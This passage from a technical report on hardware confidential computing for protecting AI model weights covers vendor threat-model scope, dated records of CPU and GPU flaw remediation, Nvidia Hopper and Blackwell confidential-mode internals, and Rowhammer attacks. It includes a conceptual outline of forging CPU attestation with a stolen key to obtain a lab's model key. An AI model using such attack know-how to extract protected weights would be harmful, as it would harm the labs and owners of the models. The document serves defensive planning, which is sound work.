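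The first reading is right for server SGX and for replay. For TDX, the second reading has real support, since a careful buyer could have concluded from the white paper that TDX would stop TEE.fail. AMD's formal position has changed less, but its sales material suggested broader protection than its threat model covered. A lab should rely on the most restrictive technical document it can find, because the vendor will probably cite that one when it declines a repair.

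### When "out of scope" still gets a patch

The code-execution flaw in the AMD Secure Processor was also out of scope, but AMD released the first fix thirteen days after declining to act on TEE.fail. AMD described the fix as an extra layer of defence and has not explained why it treated the two flaws differently. The most likely reason is that new firmware could fix the Secure Processor flaw, while TEE.fail exploits circuits that no update can change.

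BadRAM had a similar outcome. Intel and AMD both issued software fixes, even though the attack involves tampering with memory modules. Shen and Qin note that AMD has chosen to mitigate only some memory attacks. They connect this to how easy some of the attacks are to carry out, occasionally through software alone.

A lab can therefore hope for a fix if an out-of-scope flaw is in firmware, but it shouldn't count on a date. If the flaw is in the memory encryption, the lab should assume that the chip will never be fixed. AMD builds physical protection into some of its chips, but *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) appears to describe its Versal adaptive chips, not its EPYC server processors.

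Newer chips may not restore the missing guarantee either. In 2021, Intel announced that it would drop SGX from its 11th- and 12th-generation client processors. *SecScale* attributes this decision to the difficulty of protecting more than 256 MB of memory. The dropped version of SGX was the one that guaranteed freshness. Its enclaves were far too small for a large model's weights, but they could have held the key that decrypts the weights.

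Threat models also exclude some attacks that need no physical access. A copy of AMD's threat-model table on Rust Digger, a website about Rust software, lists no protection against a hypervisor that tracks which pages or cache lines a virtual machine uses. In 2026, researchers presented TDXRay, a set of tools for tracking memory use in this way on Intel TDX. AMD replied, in a document also titled *TDXRay*, that its own threat model already excluded all the techniques involved.

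### Questions to ask about a scope statement

- Which attackers does it exclude? "Physical attacks" may cover anything from opening the chip to spending a few minutes with a memory module. Side channels may be on a separate list.
- Does it treat reading, altering and replaying memory separately? TDX offers partial protection against reading and none against physical replay.
- Which mode does the promise apply to, and can the lab's verifier confirm that the mode is on?
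- Does the attacker need the lab's own server? A guarded building keeps DDRop out but does not stop forgeries made with another machine's key, so the verifier also needs a way to accept only known processors.
- Could an update reach the flaw? If so, the vendor may still release one, as AMD did for the Secure Processor.
- When did the vendor write the statement, and has it changed? Labs should keep dated copies, since Intel's 2025 paper describes weaker protection than its TDX white paper.
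- Is the statement a commitment? On the first page of its SEV-SNP white paper, AMD calls the protections it describes goals and does not guarantee them, so even an attack within scope comes with no promised repair date.

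## Measuring how long past fixes took

Past CPU flaws give some idea of how long a lab might wait for a repair when a flaw is within scope. Where the dates are known, vendors had a first patch ready within about eight months of the first report. Chips without the flaw took from no time to more than four years. Most of the short waits were luck, because the vendor had already designed the replacement chip when it learned of the flaw.

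### Six stops on the clock

"How long did the fix take?" has several answers, depending on where the clock stops.

1. Report to the vendor. The clock starts on the day a researcher first tells the vendor. Where that date is missing, the date of publication has to stand in for it, which makes the wait look shorter than it was.
2. First patch to server makers. AMD states that the release dates in its May 2026 notice are the days it gave firmware to server makers. BIOS updates for operators come later.
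3. Public disclosure. From this day, anyone can read how the attack works.
4. Enforcement in attestation. This is the first day on which verifiers can refuse unpatched machines. For Intel, it is the day the default reference data changes. AMD's customers set their own minimum versions, so the earliest possible day is the one on which AMD publishes the minimum.
5. First immune silicon on sale. This is the launch month of the first later chip that lacks the flaw or has the repair built in.
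6. Immune silicon offered with the TEE switched on. A chip can be immune and still be useless to a lab if it has no TEE, or if the BIOS and hypervisor don't support the TEE yet.

For a lab, remediation time ends at enforcement if a patch can fix the flaw, and at the last milestone if only a new chip can. The milestones don't always come in this order, because chips immune to a flaw are sometimes on sale before anyone reports it.

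### Fabricked, date by date

Fabricked, the attack that misroutes the AMD Secure Processor's writes, has the most complete set of dates. Schlüter and colleagues reported it to AMD in August 2025. According to AMD's advisory, server makers received corrected firmware for Zen 5 on 26 November, for Zen 3 on 2 December and for Zen 4 on 15 December. The first patch therefore came 87 to 117 days after the report, a range because the researchers don't give the day in August.

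AMD published its advisory on 14 April 2026, when the embargo lifted (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, 2026). Server makers therefore had 120 to 139 days to prepare BIOS updates before the details became public. If they took 98 days, the median that van Schaik, Seto and colleagues measured for AMD microcode, the updates were ready in March. Half of the updates in that survey took longer, though, and no public record shows when operators installed the Fabricked update. Tom's Hardware advises customers to ask their cloud provider.

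A lab could start enforcing the fix on 14 April, because the advisory gave the minimum version numbers. It took between 226 and 256 days to get from report to enforcement, and the firmware was already finished for roughly half of that time.

Fixes for the embedded versions of the same processors took longer. AMD dates the firmware 2 January 2026 for embedded Zen 3 and 2 February 2026 for embedded Zen 4. When the advisory came out, it listed no firmware version for embedded Zen 5, only a target of April 2026. Because repair dates for the same flaw can differ by months between products, a planner needs the date for the exact product.

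### The dated record

The table below applies the six stops to ten cases. The chip dates are the launch months from Intel's and AMD's product announcements. "Unknown" means the advisories, papers and news reports used for the table give no date.

| Flaw | Reported to vendor | First patch to server makers | Public disclosure | Enforced in attestation | First immune chip on sale | Immune chip with TEE on |
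|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 3 January 2018 | Earlier in 2018 than disclosure | 14 August 2018 | Unknown | August 2018 (Whiskey Lake) | August 2018, laptops only |
| Plundervolt | 7 June 2019 | By 10 December 2019 | 10 December 2019 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| SGAxe | Unknown | Unknown | 2020 | Unknown | August 2019 (Ice Lake laptops) | August 2019, laptops only |
| ÆPIC Leak | December 2021 | By 9 August 2022 | 9 August 2022 | 29 November 2022, or January 2023 for popular servers | January 2023 (Sapphire Rapids) | January 2023 |
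| Downfall | Unknown | By 8 August 2023 | 8 August 2023 | 19 September 2023 | November 2021 (Alder Lake) | January 2023 (Sapphire Rapids) |
| SEV's missing integrity | Unknown | None possible | December 2016 | No patch to enforce | March 2021 (third-generation EPYC) | After August 2021 on standard Linux |
| Ciphertext side channel | Unknown | Unknown, and only partial | 2021 | Unknown | October 2024 (Zen 5 EPYC) | Unknown |
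| CacheWarp | Unknown | Unknown | 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fabricked | August 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 14 April 2026 | From 14 April 2026, by each customer | None listed | None listed |
| Mior | Unknown | 12 August 2026, with more planned for December | November 2026 | Unknown | None listed | None listed |

Some of these dates depend on judgement. The ciphertext row lists Zen 5 as immune because it can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, although that feature is optional. The 51-month wait for new chips to fix SEV's missing integrity protection starts from the date Hetzelt and Buhren posted their analysis. Starting from SEVered, the first attack in the record that exploited the gap on a real EPYC server, would shorten the wait to 34 months.

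ÆPIC Leak is the hardest to classify because Intel lists its repair on Sapphire Rapids as part hardware and part software. If that repair didn't count, the first immune Xeon server chip after Ice Lake would be Sierra Forest, launched in June 2024, and the wait would grow from 13 months to 30.

### How long patches took

Four cases have both a report date and a date by which a patch existed. Fabricked was patched fastest, in three to four months. Plundervolt took at most six months, Foreshadow a little over seven, and ÆPIC Leak about eight. The median is just under seven months, but with four cases it is only the average of the middle two.

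The three Intel figures are upper limits because they run to the day of disclosure, and Intel may have finished earlier. It did so for Foreshadow. Intel told eWEEK (2018) that it had released the microcode "earlier this year" and that the matching operating-system and hypervisor updates were available from the day of disclosure. Amazon and Microsoft told customers the week of the disclosure that they had already protected their clouds. A large cloud company may therefore be protected months before a customer that runs the same chips in its own server room and learns of the flaw from the news.

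The fix for Mior, the later attack on the same AMD ownership table, also comes in two parts. The Hacker News reported the attack in November 2026, a month before AMD planned to send server makers the second part. If those makers also take about 98 days, many servers will not have the full fix until spring 2027.

Enforcement added six weeks for Downfall and sixteen weeks for ÆPIC Leak. On popular servers, the ÆPIC Leak patch became enforceable only in January 2023, about thirteen months after the report. Intel launched Sapphire Rapids, which fixed the flaw in hardware, that same month. A patch is normally much faster than a new chip, but in this case a lab that depended on attestation benefited little from that speed.

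Intel's current default would be slower still, at more than nineteen months from report to enforcement by default. The four cases with report dates took a median of about seven and a half months to reach publication, and the grace period adds twelve. A lab can avoid most of the grace period by asking for Intel's early data.

### How long new chips took

Six of the ten cases have a known immune chip. For SGAxe and Downfall, that chip was on sale before the public learned of the flaw, so the wait after publication was zero. For the others, the wait was about 8 months (Foreshadow), 13 months (ÆPIC Leak), between 34 and 45 months (the ciphertext side channel) and 51 months (SEV's missing integrity). The median of all six is ten and a half months.

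That median is misleading as a forecast. A processor takes years to go from design to sale, so no vendor can start designing a chip after a report and sell it eight or thirteen months later. In at least four of the six cases (Foreshadow, SGAxe, ÆPIC Leak and Downfall), the immune chip must have been in design, or already finished, when the vendor heard of the flaw, so the wait depended on how close that chip already was to release.

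Foreshadow shows how this can happen. Intel received the first report of it on 3 January 2018, the day Meltdown, a closely related flaw, became public. Intel had therefore already been working on Meltdown. Its table lists the earlier Whiskey Lake stepping as unaffected by either flaw. Most likely, a circuit change meant for Meltdown also stopped Foreshadow, or needed only a small addition to do so. Intel would not have had this head start on a flaw unrelated to one it was already fixing.

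The two remaining cases, which took roughly three and four years, are a better guide to how long a repair takes when it needs new circuits. Even these figures may be too low, because both are measured from when the flaw was published rather than when it was reported to the vendor, and AMD may have begun designing Zen 5 before it learned of the ciphertext problem.

| Interval | Cases | Range | Median |
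|---|---|---|---|
| Report to first patch | 4 | 3 to 8 months | Just under 7 months |
| Report to publication | 4 | 6 to 8 months | About 7½ months |
| Publication to default enforcement (Intel) | 2 | 6 to 16 weeks | Too few cases |
| Report or publication to first immune chip | 6 | Zero to 51 months | 10½ months |
| The same, without chips that were certainly in design | 2 | About 3 to 4¼ years | Too few cases |

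Waiting for an immune chip that also supports enclaves can add more time. Alder Lake, released in November 2021, was immune to Downfall, but Intel had dropped SGX from that generation, so enclave owners had to wait another 14 months for Sapphire Rapids. The wait was longer for Foreshadow. Whiskey Lake was a laptop chip, and Cooper Lake, an immune server chip, apparently had no SGX. Anyone who wanted enclaves on Intel's large Xeon Scalable servers had to wait for Ice Lake in April 2021, 39 months after the report.

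### Why the real wait may be longer

These numbers come from very few flaws, which researchers made famous. By comparison, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) counted more than 200 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's advisories for a single round in November 2026. Some were critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and some of the vulnerabilities had no fix yet. It isn't clear whether fame makes the patch times look shorter or longer, because vendors may hurry before a conference talk, but the attacks that win attention also tend to be harder to fix. Flaws in circuits and designs are overrepresented among the ten, so the sample doesn't show that most flaws need a new chip.

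A median of completed repairs also leaves out the flaws that nobody repairs. AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, so that case has no end date and cannot enter the calculation. TEE.fail, Battering RAM and DDRop are the memory attacks for which no vendor has announced a hardware fix. Adding them to the six silicon cases would raise the median to 34 to 45 months, the time taken to fix the ciphertext side channel and more than three times the original figure.

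The first patch may also be incomplete. A table like the one above would record the Transient Scheduler Attacks, disclosed on 8 July 2025, as repaired, but AMD's microcode for the gaps that *SKYFALL* exploited is dated 12 August 2026, 13 months later. Fabricked and Mior are separate flaws, but together they exposed Zen 5 servers for longer than either flaw's own interval. Mior also worked on firmware from before the Fabricked fix, so such a server had at least one way into its ownership table from August 2025 until August 2026, and possibly until the platform firmware planned for December.

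Embargoes also hide part of the delay. Between report and publication, a lab doesn't know it has a problem, so it can't change its policy. Someone else may already have found the same flaw. CERT-EU's *Speculative Execution Attack on Intel Processors* (2018) notes that two teams told Intel about Foreshadow in January 2018. The second team had worked independently and reported it only 20 days after the first, according to the dates Van Bulck and colleagues give. A third group could have found it and kept quiet. The attack leaves no trace in typical log files, so a customer who learned of it that August could not have checked whether anyone had used it in the previous seven months.

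For many flaws, the length of the embargo is unknown because the vendor publishes the patch date but not the report date. One flaw in AMD's May 2026 notice, CVE-2024-36343, has an identifier from 2024, but AMD did not send server makers the firmware for its EPYC 4004 chips until 25 January 2026. If AMD assigned the identifier when it learned of the flaw, the patch took more than a year, longer than any of the four patch times above. This is weak evidence, because vendors reserve identifiers in blocks and may use them later.

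## Which parts of an Nvidia GPU's protection can be patched

Nvidia can change most of the software and firmware behind Hopper's confidential mode after selling the GPU, and a lab can install some of these updates without waiting for the operator. The boot ROM, each GPU's identity key, the encryption circuits and the memory are permanent. It is harder to tell how quickly Nvidia repairs flaws in this mode, because its advisories for Hopper firmware rarely show when it learned of them.

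### How an H100 sets up a confidential session

The steps below show how the mode works on the H100, a Hopper GPU. They combine Nvidia's account, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), with what Gu and colleagues reconstructed from outside the company.

1. Reset. The operator switches confidential mode on, and the change takes effect when the GPU resets. The GPU locks its memory during the reset and erases it, so nothing remains from the previous user.

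2. Secure boot. The Foundation Security Processor starts from its boot ROM, which checks the signature on the processor's firmware. On some servers a separate security chip checks it too. The driver in the confidential virtual machine then supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor, and the Foundation Security Processor checks that signature before the firmware runs.

3. Session keys. The driver and the GPU System Processor agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it. Of these, 32 belong to the copy engines, the circuits that move data into and out of the GPU.

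4. Attestation. The GPU combines a secret in its fuses with fingerprints of its firmware to make an attestation key. Its permanent identity key signs a certificate for that key. The lab's verifier checks the certificates and the signed report, and the GPU accepts no work until the virtual machine marks it as ready.

5. Transfer. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. The virtual machine therefore encrypts the weights and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. A copy engine fetches them, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into a protected region of GPU memory. Both ends count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so an old message fails if an attacker sends it again.

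6. Isolation. The host can normally read a GPU's memory and control registers over PCIe. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the protected region and hides most registers. The GPU also disables its debugging port and gives the server's management controller only basic health information.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16 MB window of registers, four bytes at a time. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the four million reads returned zero, but 1,042 still returned a value. Nvidia doesn't document what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether the visible ones matter.

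### Changeable and fixed parts

| Part | Layer | Can it change on a sold GPU? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in the virtual machine | Driver | Yes, the lab installs it |
| GPU System Processor firmware | Signed firmware | Yes, it comes with the driver |
| VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card | Signed firmware | Yes, but the operator installs it |
| Verifier and reference data | Software outside the GPU | Yes, the lab and Nvidia control them |
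| Firewall | Circuits that firmware configures | Probably the rules, but not the circuits |
| Copy-engine encryption | Circuits | Only how software manages the keys |
| Boot ROM | Boot ROM | No public sign of a way to patch it |
| Device identity key | Root key | No, but Nvidia can revoke its certificate |
| GPU memory and its connections | Circuits and overall design | No |

For the second row, GPUs have an advantage over CPUs, whose firmware fixes usually depend on the operator and the server maker. Firmware for the GPU System Processor comes with the driver, which is part of the image that the lab builds. A lab could therefore install a fix for this firmware on the day Nvidia publishes it and require the new image at the next key release. The lab would still depend on the operator to fix a flaw in the VBIOS.

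Hopper's attestation key depends on the firmware's contents, so a key stolen from a faulty version should not match the key for a corrected version. This limits the damage from faulty firmware. Buhren and Krachenfels proposed the same idea for AMD. But the identity key can certify any attestation key, so the scheme fails if faulty firmware lets an attacker use the identity key directly. Only the SEC2 controller can access the identity key, but public documents don't show whether SEC2's firmware can still use it freely after the GPU has started.

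If someone extracted a GPU's identity key, Nvidia could revoke that GPU's certificate. The owner could then no longer use the GPU for confidential work, because Nvidia cannot put a new key in the fuses. The stolen key would not expose other cards, since each H100 has a different key. Nertney writes that Nvidia destroys its own copies of the private keys during manufacture.

However, Nvidia can program some fuses after sale, and it repairs certain Hopper GPUs this way by permanently disabling a faulty memory channel. The change also altered the measurements in the attestation report, so healthy GPUs failed attestation with older drivers. Nvidia fixed this with driver 550.127.05 and said the failures were not a security vulnerability. These repairs don't show that Nvidia could correct a boot ROM the same way. On the Tegra X1, the games-console chip, Nvidia could correct the ROM through fuses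 only in the factory.

Software can work around a limit in fixed circuits, as it did with the copy engines. These engines use AES-GCM encryption, which becomes unsafe if the same key is used twice with the same message count. In the first general release of the H100's confidential mode, Nvidia told customers to restart the virtual machine when they reached the standard's limit for one key. Later software could change keys during a session in some modes.

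Models too large for one GPU have a more serious problem. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode lets one virtual machine use eight GPUs, but Nvidia (2025) states in its release notes that data sent between those GPUs is not encrypted. Two years earlier, Nertney's white paper had said that anything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. Gu and colleagues attribute the lack of encryption to performance. They also describe how GPUs could in principle exchange encrypted data through a small unprotected area of their memory, so an update might be able to add it, though this would reduce speed. Nvidia has instead turned to Blackwell, the next generation, for encrypted links.

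An update is least likely to help protect GPU memory. An H100's stacked memory is in the same package as the processor and holds the model's weights unencrypted. The memory is protected from tapping because it is difficult to open the package without destroying the chip. Nvidia excludes this kind of attack from its threat model.

### Refusing old GPU firmware

A GPU running genuine but outdated firmware can pass Nvidia's attestation. The attestation report identifies the driver and VBIOS versions, and the verifier downloads the signed reference values for those same versions, so the old firmware can match them.

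Nvidia can make an old version fail verification by revoking the certificate on that version's reference file. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists "good", "revoked" and "unknown" among the results a verifier can return for the VBIOS file's certificate. A lab should check this result and also set its own minimum versions, as it would for AMD. It should get the revocation status from Nvidia each time it releases a key, because an offline verifier may rely on an old copy, as Nertney warns.

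It is less clear whether Nvidia's GPUs block rollback to older firmware. Nertney lists attacks that reinstall old software among those the H100 should resist, and Nvidia's servers have used a separate chip to check for revoked firmware since the Ampere generation. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says customers using confidential mode cannot go back from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier because this is "not supported". That may mean the hardware refuses the old version, or only that Nvidia won't help a customer who installs it. The difference matters because old firmware let attackers extract keys from patched AMD chips.

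### What the IBM and Ohio State researchers found

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University studied a server with H100 GPUs and AMD processors running SEV-SNP. Much of the system is closed, so they recorded activity in the parts of the driver that Nvidia publishes, and substituted their own version of the OpenSSL library to see when Nvidia's closed software encrypted something. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile operator could.

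They identified six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU. The last column of the table is inferred from which parts handle each path.

| Path | What a hostile host could see or change | Likely place for a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Queue positions and message details, which could let it reorder, repeat or drop commands | Driver and GPU firmware |
| Small transfers through that processor | Roughly how large a transfer is, from its timing | Driver and GPU firmware |
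| Reports of memory faults | When a new fault occurs | GPU firmware, possibly |
| Shared CPU and GPU addresses | Queue pointers and completion signals used during setup | Driver and GPU firmware |
| Erasing GPU memory | The erase commands, and completion signals that it could alter | Driver, and possibly SEC2's circuits |
| CUDA, which carries weights and programs | Unknown | Unknown |

The clearest weakness was in the command path, where Nvidia encrypts the commands but leaves the information used to manage the queue in plaintext. The table that leads to the queue begins with its own address, so a hostile host can find it in a large memory by searching for a page whose first number matches the page's location. By changing the queue's read and write positions, the host could then affect which commands run and in what order.

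None of this amounted to stealing a model. In the setup path, for example, an attacker might redirect SEC2 to a different list of commands, but SEC2 checks the commands' signature and should reject forged ones. Gu and colleagues' slides describe the result as protection for "bulk data, but not always the context around it."

Gu and colleagues could say least about the path that matters most to a lab, the one its weights take to the GPU. That path runs through CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running programs on its GPUs, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed source. They saw CUDA obtain keys for the copy engines and for SEC2, which fits the encrypted transfer described above, but they could only infer how CUDA uses them. So nobody outside Nvidia has publicly confirmed that the whole path is secure.

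Updates could probably protect most of the exposed details, and Nvidia has already changed part of this system through the driver. Earlier drivers used one key for both erasing memory and other work, while newer ones have two keys reserved for erasure. One of those is still unused, and Gu and colleagues suspect Nvidia may use it to encrypt the erase commands. The completion signals may be harder to protect because SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it. If that limit is built into the hardware, Nvidia would have to send the signals through another part of the GPU.

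Gu and colleagues sent all their findings to Nvidia's product security team. Their paper reports no reply, fix or date. Some of the findings may be outdated, because one of their two test machines used driver 550.54.15, from the first general release, and the GPUs' VBIOS was older than the minimum Nvidia set in August 2025.

### Nvidia's advisories for Hopper firmware

Nvidia's published Hopper flaws are less alarming than the CPU flaws, as Nvidia describes them. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists two that firmware 1.6.0 fixed. CVE-2024-0114 let someone who controlled the server's management controller take over a second controller that manages the GPU board, and possibly steal or alter data. CVE-2024-0141 let a customer with access to a GPU disrupt it through its VBIOS. The Council does not mention confidential mode, in which the H100 is supposed to keep the management controllers from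 accessing customers' data.

The 1.6.0 release also had a fault that could make a GPU disappear from the server after a power cycle. Nvidia fixed it in 1.7.0. Operators who installed the security update promptly were exposed to this fault, which may make operators slower to install the next update.

In September 2025, Nvidia disclosed a VBIOS misconfiguration that let an attacker set "an unsafe debug access level". CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025) lists Hopper firmware up to and including 1.7.1 as affected. GCVE (2025) describes a matching flaw in a component called LS10. Debug access matters because several attacks on AMD's confidential virtual machines ended with the attacker switching on debugging. But Nvidia lists only denial of service as a harm for both flaws, and the entries don't specify whether the setting works in confidential mode.

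The dates for this flaw partly show how long it took to patch. Vulners' *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) dates Nvidia's bulletin to 2 September. Nvidia's August release notes already required firmware 1.8.0, the first version outside the affected range, for confidential mode on the H100, so that version was available before the public learned of the flaw. The rollback restriction also begins at 1.8.0, perhaps to keep the flawed versions off repaired machines, though Nvidia gives no reason for it.

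None of these advisories gives the date of the first report to Nvidia, so the time from report to patch is unknown. They do show that Nvidia can deliver firmware fixes to Hopper GPUs already in use. None of the flaws they describe is known to have let an attacker read weights from a confidential session, so they aren't evidence of how Nvidia would respond to an attack that did.

### How a CPU flaw defeats a sound GPU

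A lab using Hopper's confidential mode also depends on every fix for the CPU, because the virtual machine holds the unencrypted weights before the GPU receives them. A host that used Fabricked on AMD or DDRop on Intel could copy the weights from the virtual machine's memory without attacking the GPU.

Even if the virtual machine erases the weights after sending them, an attacker may still be able to recover them. The machine's memory also holds the session keys, and the host can record everything that passes through the bounce buffer, so an attacker who recorded the transfer and later read the right key could decrypt the weights. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine, which controls the GPU, could also make the GPU send data back.

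With a CPU attestation key stolen through TEE.fail, an attacker does not need to break into the lab's virtual machine at all. GPU attestation proves that the GPU is genuine, but only the CPU's attestation shows that the software using it is inside a protected virtual machine. In principle, the attacker could proceed as follows:

1. The attacker runs ordinary, unprotected software on a machine with a genuine Nvidia GPU.
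2. The software opens a confidential session with the GPU and obtains a valid report from it.
3. The attacker uses the stolen CPU key to sign a false statement that the lab's approved software is running in a protected virtual machine.
4. The lab's verifier receives a true GPU report and a forged CPU report, accepts both and releases the model key to the attacker.

To fix this, the lab has to reject the stolen CPU key. New GPU firmware would not help, since the GPU's report was correct. A GPU system therefore takes at least as long to fix as the CPU beside it, and a lab that checks only the GPU's version numbers leaves the CPU unchecked.

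### Rowhammer: a hardware fault that Nvidia couldn't patch

Rowhammer is the best public example of Nvidia handling a flaw in hardware that updates can't change, though it is not an attack on confidential mode. Memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. Repeatedly reading one row of cells can make charge leak from neighbouring rows and flip their bits, so an attacker can change memory they have no permission to write to.

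*GPUHammer*, published in 2025, was the first Rowhammer attack on an Nvidia GPU. It caused up to eight bit flips on an A6000 workstation card. The flips could cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1% (The Hacker News, 2025). Nvidia advised owners to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs a single flipped bit and detects two. Error correction is always on in Hopper and Blackwell cards that have it built into their memory chips, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

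A second attack, GPUBreach, went further in April 2026. ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) reports that attackers extracted the weights of large language models in some demonstrations. Turning on ECC stopped this attack too, but many consumer cards don't have it.

Nvidia's advice to use error correction (ECC) against Rowhammer held for about thirteen months. In *GPUThor*, Lin and Qu (2026) found a way to read the target rows more often than the decoy rows that earlier attacks used to evade the memory's defences. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports 500 to 23,500 times more bit flips than before. With ECC on, the researchers still recorded 387 double errors that it could not repair and two triple errors that it changed to the wrong value. They could also take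 over the host computer from an ordinary GPU program.

The team reported the attack to Nvidia on 29 April 2026, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026). Nvidia issued a notice 114 days later, on 21 August. AMD took about as long to send out its first Fabricked patches, but Nvidia's notice contained no patch. Nvidia recommended using ECC together with an IOMMU, which limits how much of the host's memory a GPU can reach. OSG (2026), a research-computing group, told its members that a driver update alone would not fully fix the problem. The researchers, who published their paper on 25 August, say a complete repair needs stronger error correction or new defences built into future memory.

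These results do not show that an H100 is open to the same attack. GPUThor flipped bits on four cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), all of which use GDDR6 memory, which sits in separate chips on the card. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use stacked memory called HBM, and the researchers found no flips there. The older A100 also uses HBM, but The Next Web cites a report that the takeover method could still work on it because it has a similar type of error correction. That seems to conflict with the absence of flips, unless it means that the method would work if someone found a way to cause them.

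The attack requires running a program on the victim's GPU. Confidential mode should also prevent the operator from doing that, because the GPU is assigned to a single virtual machine. A lab would bring the risk back if it ran untrusted code next to its model. An IOMMU would help little in that case, because it mainly protects the host's memory, not the weights on the GPU.

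## What changed in silicon from Hopper to Blackwell

Updates could not fix several of the gaps in Hopper's confidential mode. Blackwell, the next generation, was Nvidia's first chance to close them with new circuits. It closed the largest gap by encrypting traffic between GPUs, although customers had to wait for a driver to use this. Blackwell also has circuits for a more direct link to the CPU, but they still need support from the rest of the server. A lab should assume that the memory on Blackwell's B200 data-centre GPU remains unencrypted.

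### Encryption between GPUs

NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. If a model is too large for one GPU, the operator splits it across several, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink. A common method, tensor parallelism, gives each GPU a slice of every layer, so the GPUs have to combine their results at every layer.

Hopper's Protected PCIe mode leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted and relies on isolation to protect it. One virtual machine gets all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, so no other customer can use the links. This does not protect the traffic from someone who taps the wiring. Nvidia made the mode generally available with its 570 series of drivers.

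An eavesdropper on NVLink would mostly see intermediate results, because each GPU keeps its own slice of the weights. Leaking these results is less serious than leaking the weights, but someone who recorded enough of each layer's inputs and outputs could in principle reconstruct its weights.

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. Software support for these circuits came later. In August 2025, Nvidia supported confidential mode on the B200 with only one GPU per virtual machine, a limit it called temporary. A forum user who tried eight GPUs found that NVLink did not appear. A later post confirmed that eight B200s worked with full encryption on the 590 driver.

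In the meantime, a lab whose model needed several GPUs could use a supported confidential mode on Hopper but not on the newer chips. AMD's customers also had to wait for software that supported SEV-ES.

Blackwell's NVLink encryption covers up to eight GPUs. GPUs in different servers cannot exchange data directly in confidential mode. The data has to travel from the first GPU to its CPU, then to the other server's CPU, and then to the second GPU (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

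### A direct link between CPU and GPU

On both generations, data normally reaches the GPU through the bounce buffer, the shared memory where the virtual machine places encrypted data for the GPU to read. Software on the CPU encrypts the data, and Asad and Grunseid found that it uses only about one processor core for each GPU's connection. They measured about 10 GB per second in one test of a B200 and 3.5 GB per second in another, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection.

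That is slow, but a model that stays on the GPUs crosses the link only once. At those speeds, loading a trillion one-byte weights would take roughly 12 to 36 seconds if eight GPUs loaded their shares at the same time. The slow link matters more if the software keeps moving weights or other data between the CPU and the GPU.

Two standards can together remove the bounce buffer. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) governs how a confidential virtual machine establishes trust in a device, and IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) protects the PCIe link.

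1. The virtual machine and the GPU establish a trust relationship.
2. The CPU then allows the GPU to read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly.
3. Circuits at both ends of the link encrypt the traffic and detect any changes to it.

Nvidia cannot deliver this improvement alone, because the GPU and the CPU must both support these standards, and any PCIe switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described the method as a future alternative for Blackwell's B100 and B200. It was still not available in 2026 on the platform that Asad and Grunseid tested, which paired B200s with Intel Xeon 6767P processors.

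Giving the GPU direct access to the virtual machine's private memory would probably hide some of what Gu and colleagues saw in shared memory on Hopper, such as queue positions and completion signals. It would also make the GPU a more dangerous part of the trusted computing base, because the CPU currently blocks the GPU from that private memory, which limits the damage that faulty GPU firmware can do there.

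### Does Blackwell encrypt its memory?

The B100 adds encryption for NVLink, as Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference*. They write that it also adds encryption for HBM, the stacked memory that holds the weights, but Nvidia's documents do not support this. The researchers had no B100 to test because no cloud company yet offered one in confidential mode.

Nertney and Mandakolathur list NVLink encryption as a difference between the two generations, but not HBM encryption. They mention keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could have caused the confusion. But that sentence covers both Hopper and Blackwell, and Chrapek and colleagues themselves report that the H100's HBM is unencrypted, so the sentence isn't evidence that Blackwell added HBM encryption.

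In its August 2025 release notes, Nvidia states that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell server card with separate memory chips, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory. The B200 entry describes an otherwise similar mode but doesn't mention this encryption. Nvidia had a good reason to treat the two differently, since an attacker can reach the wiring to separate chips more easily than connections inside the GPU's package.

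Performance tests cannot settle whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues expected memory encryption to slow the B100 noticeably, while Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode did not affect the B200's memory performance. That result is consistent with unencrypted memory, but also with encryption circuits fast enough to avoid a slowdown. Asad and Grunseid's introduction describes data as encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of the encrypted boundaries whose overhead they measured does not include GPU memory.

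For planning, a lab should assume that the B200's memory is protected like the H100's, by the firewall and the sealed package instead of encryption.

### Attesting eight GPUs together

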